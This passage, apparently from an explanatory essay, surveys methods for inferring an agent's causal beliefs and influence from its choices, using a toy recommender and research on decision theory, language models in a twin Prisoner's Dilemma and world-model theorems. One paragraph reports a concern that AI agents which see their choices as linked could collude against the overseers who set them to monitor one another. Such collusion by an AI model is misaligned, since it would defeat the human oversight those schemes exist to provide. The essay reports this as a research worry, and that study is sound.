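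Which of the two adapts matters a great deal for measuring beliefs. Take a recommender that learned to polarise by trial and error and then stopped learning. If posts no longer roused anyone beyond the usual one in ten, it would go on polarising, although the neutral post would now get more clicks. Retraining would move it to the neutral post. This shows that the training process responds to effects that run through opinion, but not that the recommender has any internal picture of opinions. A program containing nothing but the instruction "show the polarising post" could have come out of the same training. (Some training processes also pick up mere correlations with a system's own past actions, a complication for a later section.)

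To learn about the recommender's subjective model, an experimenter has to leave its parameters alone and use something it observes, such as a message, to tell it what its actions cause. This can also help separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a recommender always shows the neutral post, and the experimenter convinces it that polarising posts rouse six users in ten. If its only goal is clicks and it was mistaken about this effect, it will switch to the polarising post. If it already knew and its goal is to keep people calm, it won't. A single test like this settles one fact about the recommender's model, and recovering the whole model takes much more.

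*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for experimenting on trained agents without looking inside them. The analyst runs the agent in a simulator that can rewind to any moment, change something, and continue from there. After some exploration, the analyst writes down a hypothesis as a small causal model, with variables such as "the agent takes the left path", and estimates the missing probabilities from many simulated runs. The analyst can then use the model to predict the effects of interventions and check those predictions in the simulator. The method is slow because a person has to think of the right hypothesis, but people can follow the resulting explanations.

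In one of their six experiments, two agents had to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like A's, both agents went left 99.6 per cent of the time when the pill was on the left. The experimenters then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. When the pill was on the left, B still went left 99.6 per cent of the time, but A did so only 53.6 per cent of the time.

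A formula for the effect of the intervention explains A's result:

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(goes left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two kinds of floor. An agent that goes by the floor alone always turns left on one kind and never on the other. If each floor covers half the mazes, the answer is one half, which is close to what A did. A had learned to follow the floor.

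Moving the pill changes what a left turn leads to, and B coped without retraining. But B could see where the pill was, so it may have been applying one fixed policy, "go to the pill", to a new observation. The experiment didn't test what B would do if the controls were reversed, so that turning left took it right. It is good evidence about what each agent's choices depend on, but weaker evidence about what either agent assumes its actions do.

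### Newcomb's problem

In all these examples, people who knew the facts would agree about what the actions cause. In Newcomb's problem, people who know all the relevant facts still disagree about what the chooser should treat as within their control.

You stand in front of two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Its predictions have been right in 99 per cent of previous cases.

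Suppose you treat your choice as evidence about the prediction, and work out what to expect given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

This reasoning favors taking one box. But your choice now can't change what is already in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability f, taking it alone has an expected value of 1,000,000f dollars, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever f is.

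The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both, a difference of 0.98. If we instead set the choice with "do", as the definition of believed influence requires, the difference is 0. So someone who takes one box may know that their choice doesn't affect the contents, in which case their believed influence is zero. An observer who assumes that everyone chooses by causal effects would wrongly conclude that this person believes their choice fills the box.

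### Which links run from the choice

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use mechanism variables to show where the two sides part. In their graph, the choice and the prediction both affect the payout. The chooser's policy affects the choice, and it also affects the predictor's rule, since the predictor bases its prediction on what kind of chooser it is dealing with. Three decision theories then differ in how they calculate the expected utility of an option:

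- **Causal decision theory** (CDT) uses E[U | do(choice), observations]. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from the policy to the choice, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. Only the direct link from choice to payout counts, and the theory recommends two boxes.
- **Evidential decision theory** (EDT) uses E[U | choice, observations]. It leaves the arrows alone. The choice is evidence about the policy, hence about the prediction, and hence about the payout. The theory recommends one box.
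- **Functional decision theory** (FDT) uses E[U | do(policy)]. It intervenes further back, on the policy, so the choice and the prediction both change. It also ignores what the agent has observed so far. The theory recommends one box.

Two other problems help tell these apart. In Transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes, and the predictor has filled the second one only if it predicted you would take just that box on seeing it full. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, you and an opponent with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each of you does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but you both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

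MacDermott and colleagues also consider mixed theories. An "updateless" theory chooses a whole policy and disregards current observations, while an "updateful" one chooses an action in the light of them. Their verdicts, assuming that the second box in Transparent Newcomb is full, are:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
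| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The six theories produce only four patterns of choices. If an agent takes one box in the ordinary problem, that rules out only plain CDT among the theories in the table.

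### The case for each theory

CDT has the most natural starting point, because it seems bizarre to choose an action for any reason other than its effects. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both boxes, whatever they saw. The standard objection is that people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, while those who take one almost always leave with $1 million. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards a type of person, and that by the time you choose, it's too late to earn the reward.

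The million dollars is also the best argument for EDT. Another advantage is that an EDT agent needs to know less. MacDermott and colleagues note that it needs only records of what similar agents did and what they got, whereas a CDT agent needs something like a randomised experiment, run by an outsider whose interference the predictor could not have foreseen.

But EDT seems to give bad advice when an action is a symptom of something. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Turning down a cigarette would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't lower your risk of cancer. EDT's defenders reply that if you notice your craving, you already have that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. In a paper on models of deliberation, the philosopher Simon Huttegger argues that this defence can succeed and that EDT and CDT agree more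 widely than people had thought, though not always.

FDT does best when the agent can see what the predictor has put in the box. In Transparent Newcomb, EDT and CDT agents take the extra $1,000 even when they see a full box, so the predictor rarely fills it for them and they can expect about $11,000. An agent known to leave the $1,000 behind can expect $990,010. EDT and CDT agents would commit in advance to taking one box if they could, and FDT agents act as if they had made that commitment.

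This means leaving 1,000 dollars that you can see, with the million guaranteed either way, and many people find that hard to accept. FDT also has a deeper problem with evidence. To cooperate with its twin, an FDT agent has to treat the twin's policy as a consequence of its own, as if it could change what their shared code computes everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet say how an agent could find out about such effects, even in principle. We can ask what an FDT agent believes about its influence on its twin, but there is no agreed experiment for measuring the actual influence and comparing it with that belief. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it needs only observed associations.

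The dispute may be about more than which formula is right. Price (2011) describes two-boxers as prioritizing their causal beliefs and one-boxers their evidential ones, and uses the problem to argue for a modest subjectivism about causation. On such a view, what counts as under someone's control might depend partly on the standpoint of the person choosing.

The question is more practical for AI systems than for people, because developers can copy a program exactly and other agents can inspect its code. MacDermott and colleagues worry about safety schemes in which several AI agents police one another. Such schemes may depend on each agent treating the others' choices as independent of its own. Agents that see their choices as linked could reason their way to colluding against their overseers.

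The adaptation test from the beginning of this section also applies here. Let the predictor's accuracy be a. Conditioning on the choice favours one box when 1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, or a > 0.5005. An EDT agent would therefore switch to two boxes if the predictor became no better than a coin toss, while a CDT agent takes two boxes whatever the accuracy. An experimenter can vary only the predictor's accuracy to see whether the agent treats the link between prediction and choice as a reason to act.

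### Newcomb-like questions for language models

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

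Strong models now know the subject very well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98 per cent of the 407 questions correctly, but this score doesn't show which theory the model would follow. Oesterheld and co-authors had earlier found that more capable models tended to be more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic found the same in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. But as the table suggests, many answers that fit EDT also fit FDT, so a preference for one box doesn't reveal how a model thinks its choice is linked to the outcome. Recommending an option in a thought experiment is also different from choosing it.

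Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices more directly and varied the strength of the link. They had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Each model made ten choices at each similarity level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

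| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Moved sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B | Moved from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level, including 100 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most (70 per cent of the time) at 80 per cent similarity, then fell back to 0 |
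| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The six models in the first two rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity.

Kundu and colleagues describe this sort of reasoning with a number b, the probability an agent gives to the other player changing its choice in the same way if the agent changes its own. In an invented example, the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against someone who cooperates. An agent that considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b from defecting. It should keep cooperating if this is no more than 2, which means b is at least 0.5. When b is 0, this is ordinary game theory, which treats the other player's choice as fixed, and when b is 1, the agent is in effect choosing for both players. The point at which a model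 switches between cooperating and defecting is therefore a rough measure of how strongly it treats the other's choice as moving with its own.

The models' written reasoning mostly fits this account. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check it for 17 predefined kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. But GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't affect, as CDT recommends.

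However, several models cooperated less when the prompt described the same score in terms of differences instead of similarities, which shouldn't matter to an agent calculating with b. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They had no number to calculate with, so the mention of similarity alone may have changed what they did.

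## Working back from choices to the agent's causal beliefs

In Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the similarity level at which a language model began to cooperate gave a rough number for how closely it linked the other player's choice to its own. For the recommender, a switching point can give an exact number. Suppose an outsider wants to know how likely the recommender thinks the polarising post is to rouse a user, and call this probability q. Roused users click on that post with probability 0.8 and calm users with probability 0.3, so the recommender expects

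0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

clicks per user from it. The outsider now alters the neutral post so that every user clicks on it with probability c, whatever their opinion, and tells the recommender the new figure. Starting from a low value, the outsider raises c until the recommender switches to the neutral post. At that point the two posts look equally good to it, so c = 0.3 + 0.5q.

The informed recommender has q = 0.6 and switches at 0.60. The mistaken one has q = 0.1 and switches at 0.35. To calculate influence from q, the outsider also needs the recommender's estimate for the neutral post. That estimate is 0.1 for both recommenders, and subtracting it from q gives an implied influence on opinion of 0.5 for the informed recommender and 0 for the mistaken one. If the outsider didn't know the estimate for the neutral post, they could find it with a similar test that makes clicks on the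 neutral post depend on the user's opinion.

This inference assumes that the recommender optimizes only for clicks, has accurate click probabilities, chooses whichever post it expects to do better, and learns nothing new during the test.

### Telling a belief from a dislike

Suppose an informed recommender knows that the polarising post rouses people, and dislikes polarising them enough to subtract 0.25 clicks from the post's value each time it shows it. It expects 0.60 clicks from the post, so it values showing it at 0.35 and switches there. The mistaken recommender also switches at 0.35, so the two make the same choice at every value of c, even though the mistaken one doesn't know that the post rouses people.

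The outsider can separate them by changing something that matters more to a recommender that expects to rouse people. If the probability that roused users click on the polarising post rises from 0.8 to 1.0, the post is worth 0.3 + 0.7q expected clicks to a recommender, minus any distaste.

| Recommender | q | Distaste | Switches at (roused users click with 0.8) | Switches at (roused users click with 1.0) |
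|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mistaken | 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Informed, with distaste | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The change moves the switching point by 0.2q, which is 0.12 for both informed recommenders and 0.02 for the mistaken one. We can infer the belief from the size of this move, and whatever the belief doesn't explain is the distaste.

A recommender might also value some clicks less than others. If it counted a click on the polarising post as half a click, its switching point would move only half as far, and the outsider would infer q = 0.3 when the truth was 0.6. The outsider could detect this by raising the click probability for calm users as well as roused ones. Every user is either roused or calm, so adding 0.2 to both probabilities should move the switching point by 0.2, whatever the recommender believes about opinions. If it moves by only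 0.1, the recommender is discounting clicks on the polarising post.

It's hard to see where such a list of possible tastes would end. Most theorems in this area avoid the problem by assuming that the observer already knows what the agent wants.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent that adapts

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a much more general version of the switching-point result. If an agent chooses well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities from its choices alone. Richens and Everitt conclude that any agent this adaptable must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it.

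The theorem covers local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a set amount or swapping its two values. The observer can also mix interventions, so that one happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The agent knows the mixture but not which intervention will occur. If the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, directly or indirectly.

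The theorem requires a task in which no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could make the same choices without knowing anything. The theorem can also fail in exceptional cases, such as when a variable changes how widely another one varies but never changes the average utility. These cases are so rare that the theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense.

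The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Take a forecaster that guesses whether an unseen user is roused or calm and scores 1 for a correct guess. Suppose 70 per cent of users are roused if there is an ugly debate on television and 20 per cent if there isn't. An observer can recover the first figure as follows:

- Make the debate go ahead. The forecaster guesses "roused".
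- Find an intervention that would make it guess "calm", such as forcing every user to be calm.
- Mix the two, with the debate happening with probability w and the forced calm otherwise. The chance that a user is roused is now 0.7w. The forecaster changes its guess when this equals one half, at w = 0.714.
- Divide 0.5 by 0.714 to get 0.7.

The observer then mixes cancelling the debate with forcing every user to be roused. The forecaster changes its guess when the weight on cancelling is 0.625, so 0.5/0.625 = 80 per cent of users are calm without the debate. Without asking the forecaster about the debate, the observer has learned that the debate raises the share of roused users from 20 to 70 per cent, so the graph needs an arrow from debate to opinion.

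In general, suppose the agent's preferred decision beats the alternative by A under the first intervention and loses to it by B under the second. The critical weight is then B/(A + B). If the second intervention fixes every variable, the observer can calculate B from the utility function and solve for A.

Richens and Everitt also cover agents whose choices fall short of the best one by up to some amount δ. When δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to it. For example, if the forecaster tolerated a loss of 0.05 per guess, it might switch anywhere between weights of 0.68 and 0.75, and the observer could only tell that the true probability, 70 per cent, was between 67 and 74 per cent. The recovered graph can also miss weak causal links.

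The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that keeps its utility high despite many kinds of disturbances has to know how the immediate causes of that utility work, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so choosing well requires knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

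In these results, an agent has "learned" a causal model if anything that someone could work out from the model, they could also work out from the agent's complete policy. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form. It also assumes that the agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal only part of the model.

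### When the decision affects the rest of the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision can't affect any other variable that affects its utility. The forecaster meets this condition because its guess doesn't change anyone's mood, but the recommender fails it because the post affects opinion, which affects clicks. The assumption excludes every intermediate variable on which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive, since such a variable must lie on a path from the decision to the utility. This matters a lot for measuring what an agent thinks it controls, because the theorem shows that a robust agent must know how its surroundings work but doesn't cover the agent's own influence over them.

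They expected the result to extend to other tasks. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that it holds under mediation, meaning that the agent's actions affect its environment, as they do in most practical tasks. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car whose route changes how full the lanes are, and so changes the flow of traffic and what other drivers do. Ceriscioli and Mohan also provide an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from an agent's optimal choices and can use what the observer already knows. They identify conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

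Mixtures of interventions can reveal an agent's own influence, as in the recommender example. Suppose the recommender's posts have their usual effects with probability w, and otherwise something outside the system calms every user. The expected number of clicks is then 0.3 + 0.5qw for the polarising post and 0.40 for the neutral one. The informed recommender shows the polarising post only when w is above one third. The two posts have equal expected clicks at that threshold, so the observer can calculate q = 0.2/w = 0.6.

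The mistaken recommender never shows the polarising post under these mixtures, so the observer can conclude only that q is at most 0.2. To find q exactly, the observer needs the opposite mixture, in which something outside sometimes rouses every user. The mistaken recommender switches to the polarising post once this happens more than 11 per cent of the time, and from that threshold the observer can work out that q = 0.1.

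However, the theorems don't apply to the mistaken recommender, because it isn't close to optimal. An agent that does well after every change can't be far wrong about anything that matters to its utility, so a model recovered from its choices is approximately a model of the world.

*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), a summary of a thesis project, proposes to study agents that fall short of this standard. One question is which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate in pursuit of its goals. The project has no results yet.

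### Giving the agent either-or goals

An observer can also change the agent's goal and leave the environment as it is. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept goals as instructions and can see the full state of their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These transition probabilities describe what the agent's actions do, so the paper's result, unlike Richens and Everitt's, directly concerns the agent's influence.

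A goal can be a sequence of things to achieve in order, and the goal's depth is the length of that sequence. The agent has to be reasonably competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks. Imagine a version of the recommender that deals repeatedly with a single user, who calms down again after being roused. To find out how often the polarising post rouses this user, the observer tells the recommender to complete either of these:

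- Show the polarising post first. Then show it 50 more times, each time when the user is calm, and rouse the user on at most k of those occasions.
- Show the neutral post first. Then show the polarising post 50 times in the same way, and rouse the user on more than k occasions.

The first post shows which task the recommender has chosen. When k is low, rousing the user more than k times is the easier task, but as k rises the other becomes easier. If the true probability is 0.6, an optimal recommender switches tasks at k = 30, the median number of successes in 50 attempts. The algorithm subtracts a half from this k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 29.5/50 = 0.59. For the neutral post, whose true probability is 0.1, the same method gives 0.09. The difference of 0.50 is the recommender's influence on the user's opinion.

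If P is the true transition probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101. If P = 0.6, an optimal agent's choices at that depth let us estimate P to within 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9, which might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same accuracy at depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its success rate on very long tasks stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible rate. Rare transitions are an exception, because an agent can meet this standard without having learned them.

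Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can work on agents that fail at some goals. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, but the agents planned with explicit models they had built. The claim that agents without an explicit model also contain a world model therefore rests on the theorem, not on this experiment.

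The paper also proves that this kind of method reveals nothing about transition probabilities when the agent is myopic, meaning competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action. A recommender trying to rouse a user immediately needs to know which post is more likely to do so, but not how likely either post is to succeed. Its choices are even compatible with a world in which all its actions have the same effects, because every choice would then be optimal.

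This is consistent with the switching-point test, even though the recommender in that test also cares only about the next click. In that test, the outsider supplied a known probability, c, for the recommender to compare with the polarising post. With a myopic goal of the kind in the theorem, the agent only has to compare actions whose effects are all unknown to the observer.

### The world's model or the agent's

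Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model. They contrast this with representation theorems, which start from someone's choices and construct beliefs and a utility function that would explain them. This may be possible even for an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing.

They also point out that changing one assumption turns their result into a theorem about subjective models. The observer now assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but the algorithm now returns the agent's model.

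Suppose the mistaken recommender faces the either-or choice about the polarising post. It thinks that the post rouses a user one time in ten, so it changes tasks at k = 5, and the algorithm returns an implied influence of 0.09. An observer who assumes that the recommender is competent will treat this as actual influence and wrongly conclude that the post hardly ever rouses anyone. An observer who assumes only that the recommender acts consistently on its beliefs will correctly treat it as the influence the recommender believes the post has. An observer can't tell from the choices which assumption is right, but can test the assumption of competence by showing the posts to some users and counting how many become roused.

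The algorithm can underestimate what an agent knows. If an agent has an excellent model but plans badly with it, its choices will look like those of an agent with a poor model. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

An agent also doesn't need a full causal model to be good at many goals. Suppose a user's opinion and the anger in the user's comments always change in the same step. An agent that knows how its posts affect the two together can pursue any goal concerning them without knowing which one causes the other. It would need to know the direction of causation if a moderator started removing the anger from comments. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

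### Predictions from a single environment

The theorems so far assume the observer can study the agent under an enormous range of interventions or goals. In practice, an observer often has records from only one environment and wants to predict what the agent will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can infer from such records. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it's right about the effects of its decisions in the environment the records come from. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out when an outside intervention fixes another variable.

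In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the records, A helps 40 per cent of patients and B helps 60 per cent. The AI now has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the records equally well but disagree about these patients:

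| Model | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Second | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |

The AI could be acting on either model, so nobody can tell from the records which treatment it would choose.

The problem is that 60 per cent of the patients in the records didn't have healthy blood pressure, and nobody knows how they would have responded to each treatment if they had. Before ruling out decision d* in favour of d, the observer has to allow for the worst case, in which all the patients like this would do badly under d and well under d*. If the agent observes nothing before choosing and success is all or nothing, the observer can rule out d* only if

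P(z and success, given d) > P(z and success, given d*) + 1 − P(z, given d*),

where z is the value that the outside event imposes.

The same difficulty affects the recommender. Suppose an observer wants to use its logs to work out which post the informed version would show if a television debate had roused everyone. In the logs, 48 per cent of users who saw the polarising post were roused and clicked. Of those who saw the neutral post, 4 per cent were roused and clicked, and 90 per cent were calm. Since 0.48 is less than 0.04 + 0.90, the observer can't rule out the neutral post. As far as the logs show, the recommender could expect the polarising post to get anywhere from 0.46 fewer clicks per user to 0.84 more.

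In the original example, the polarising post would do exactly 0.40 better, but only on the assumption that the random terms are independent. The logs don't establish that independence, since the users who are easily roused might also be people who click on everything. Bellot and colleagues show that causal assumptions of this kind and records from several environments can each narrow the range.

The observer can't rule out any decision, however extensive the records, in two cases. In the first, the observer and the agent know only that the way some variable works has changed, and not how. In the second, the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real objective relates to the one in the records.

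Knowing a partial link between the objectives narrows the range a little. In the medical example, B could be at most 40 percentage points worse than A for the patients on the second drug. Suppose instead that the AI has its own private standard of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's standard. B could then be up to 64 points worse by the AI's standard. With no known link, the figure rises to 100, the largest possible, and the problem of belief and desire is at its most severe.

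Some of an agent's beliefs can't be recovered from its behaviour, even in the environment where the agent is grounded. One example is whether an AI believes a decision would have turned out differently for a person if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that group membership makes no difference.

### Agents that control only one variable

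Halpern and Piermont's theorem recovers a decision maker's causal judgements from their preferences over interventions, which can be on any variable. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) point out in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that people usually control very few variables. An employee, for instance, may control only how hard they work and care only about what they earn.

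Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen have studied decision makers who control one variable and care about one other. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Ellis and Thysen's theorem for a known utility function also assumes that choices are random and follow a "logit" rule, under which better-looking actions are more likely, and that any two causes of the same variable are linked by an arrow. Under these assumptions, the choices someone makes after learning from a single dataset reveal part of their causal graph. This part includes the confounders, which are the variables the person thinks can affect both their action and something else, and the shortest causal paths to the outcome from the action and from each confounder.

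This would be little help with the recommender. Its graph has an arrow straight from post to click, so the longer path through opinion wouldn't show up in its choices. A recommender that had learned each post's overall click rate from the same data, but thought opinions had no effect on clicks, would make the same choices. To find out whether the recommender relies on opinions, the observer would have to change how they form, as in the experiments in the previous section. The theorem doesn't apply to the mistaken recommender, because the theorem excludes graphs like that one, where post and opinion both affect clicks and there is no arrow between them.

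Ambuehl and colleagues consider none of these theorems ready for use with real people. Some would require an impractical number of choices, while Ellis and Thysen's theorem assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit their causal model to data. Some evidence suggests that people have a fairly coherent causal model to recover. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, people stated their beliefs about the effects of every possible intervention on a small system. Their answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of causal graphs than random answers would have been, but the graphs left a substantial part of the variation unexplained. An observer can also ask an AI agent directly about its influence, though its answers need checking.

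### Wrong beliefs that never meet the evidence

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) explains why a false belief about influence may persist despite experience. The paper models an agent that chooses the best action according to its current causal beliefs, observes the result and updates those beliefs. The agent is in a steady state if the action is best given its beliefs and the result never changes them. It then repeats the action indefinitely.

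Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The tribe's model and the correct one, in which the ritual does nothing, both predict that the sun will rise after the ritual, so seeing it rise can't count against the tribe's belief. Skipping the ritual once would show whether the belief is true, but the tribe believes that would be a disaster.

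They contrast this with the story of a British governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the population grew. The governor's causal model was also wrong, because it left out breeding, but it led him to take the action that exposed the mistake. In the paper's version, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5 after offering it. No model he had considered possible can explain this, so he has to revise his beliefs, and he withdraws the bounty.

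Like the tribe, the mistaken recommender never tests its belief. It shows only the neutral post, and the results always match its predictions. A recommender with the opposite mistake, believing that the polarising post rouses six in ten when it really rouses one in ten, would show that post and soon discover its error. Overestimates of influence can also survive, as the tribe's does, because the tribe would have to stop acting to test it.

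An agent that doubts its causal model may experiment. Suppose the recommender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the polarising post rouses six in ten users, and that trying it on one large batch of users would settle the question. The trial is expected to lose 0.025 clicks per user in that batch, but it has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a way to gain 0.20 clicks per user in every later batch, an expected gain of 0.02. The trial is worthwhile if the recommender values each batch at more than about 56 per cent of the one before. If the recommender is certain of its model, it sees no value in the trial, however patient it is. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its set of models may be incomplete. In their account, the prospect of a surprise attracts it mainly when its familiar options are poor.

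Inattention can have a similar effect. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Schwartzstein in which people who don't attend to a variable may never learn that it matters and may grow more confident in the variables they do track. Hanna and colleagues observed this among seaweed farmers. A recommender that never records users' opinions could likewise miss how its posts affect those opinions.

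Beliefs can also keep changing indefinitely. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that each give a reward half the time. It is convinced that one of them gives a reward three quarters of the time, but it doesn't know which. Whenever it tries one option for long enough, it sees a reward about half the time and takes this as evidence that the other option is the better one, so it keeps switching forever. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from its choices would get different answers at different times, each correct only at the time it was inferred.

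When a recommender is still learning, it's safer for an outsider to run the switching-point test by starting with a high c and lowering it. The recommender then shows only neutral posts until its first switch, so that switch reveals what it believed before the test began. If c starts below 0.35 and rises, the mistaken recommender shows the polarising post, sees six users in ten become roused and begins to correct itself. By the time c reaches 0.35, it may no longer hold the belief the outsider was trying to measure.

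## Empowerment as a measure of influence

So far, we have measured influence as the difference between two probabilities, such as 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the recommender's influence on opinion. This works for two posts and two opinions, but a real recommender picks from thousands of posts, so there is no single pair of probabilities to subtract. **Empowerment**, a measure from information theory, gives one number however many actions and outcomes there are. It roughly measures how many different results an agent could reliably bring about.

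### From post to opinion in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has much less. If a user is roused with probability y and calm otherwise, the uncertainty about the user's opinion is

H(y) = −y log₂ y − (1 − y) log₂(1 − y).

The **mutual information** between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose the recommender shows each post to half its users, so that 35 per cent of all users become roused. The uncertainty about a user's opinion is then H(0.35) = 0.934 bits. Once we know which post the user saw, the uncertainty is H(0.6) = 0.971 bits for the polarising post and H(0.1) = 0.469 bits for the neutral one, or 0.720 bits on average. The post therefore gives 0.934 − 0.720 = 0.214 bits of information about the opinion.

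This figure depends on how often the recommender shows each post. If it showed everyone the polarising post, knowing the post would tell us nothing new about any user, and the mutual information would be zero even though the posts had the same effects as before. **Channel capacity** removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce. If p is the share of users who see the polarising post, the capacity from post to opinion is

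max over p of [H(0.1 + 0.5p) − p H(0.6) − (1 − p) H(0.1)].

The maximum is about 0.215 bits, and the recommender reaches it by showing the polarising post about 47 per cent of the time.

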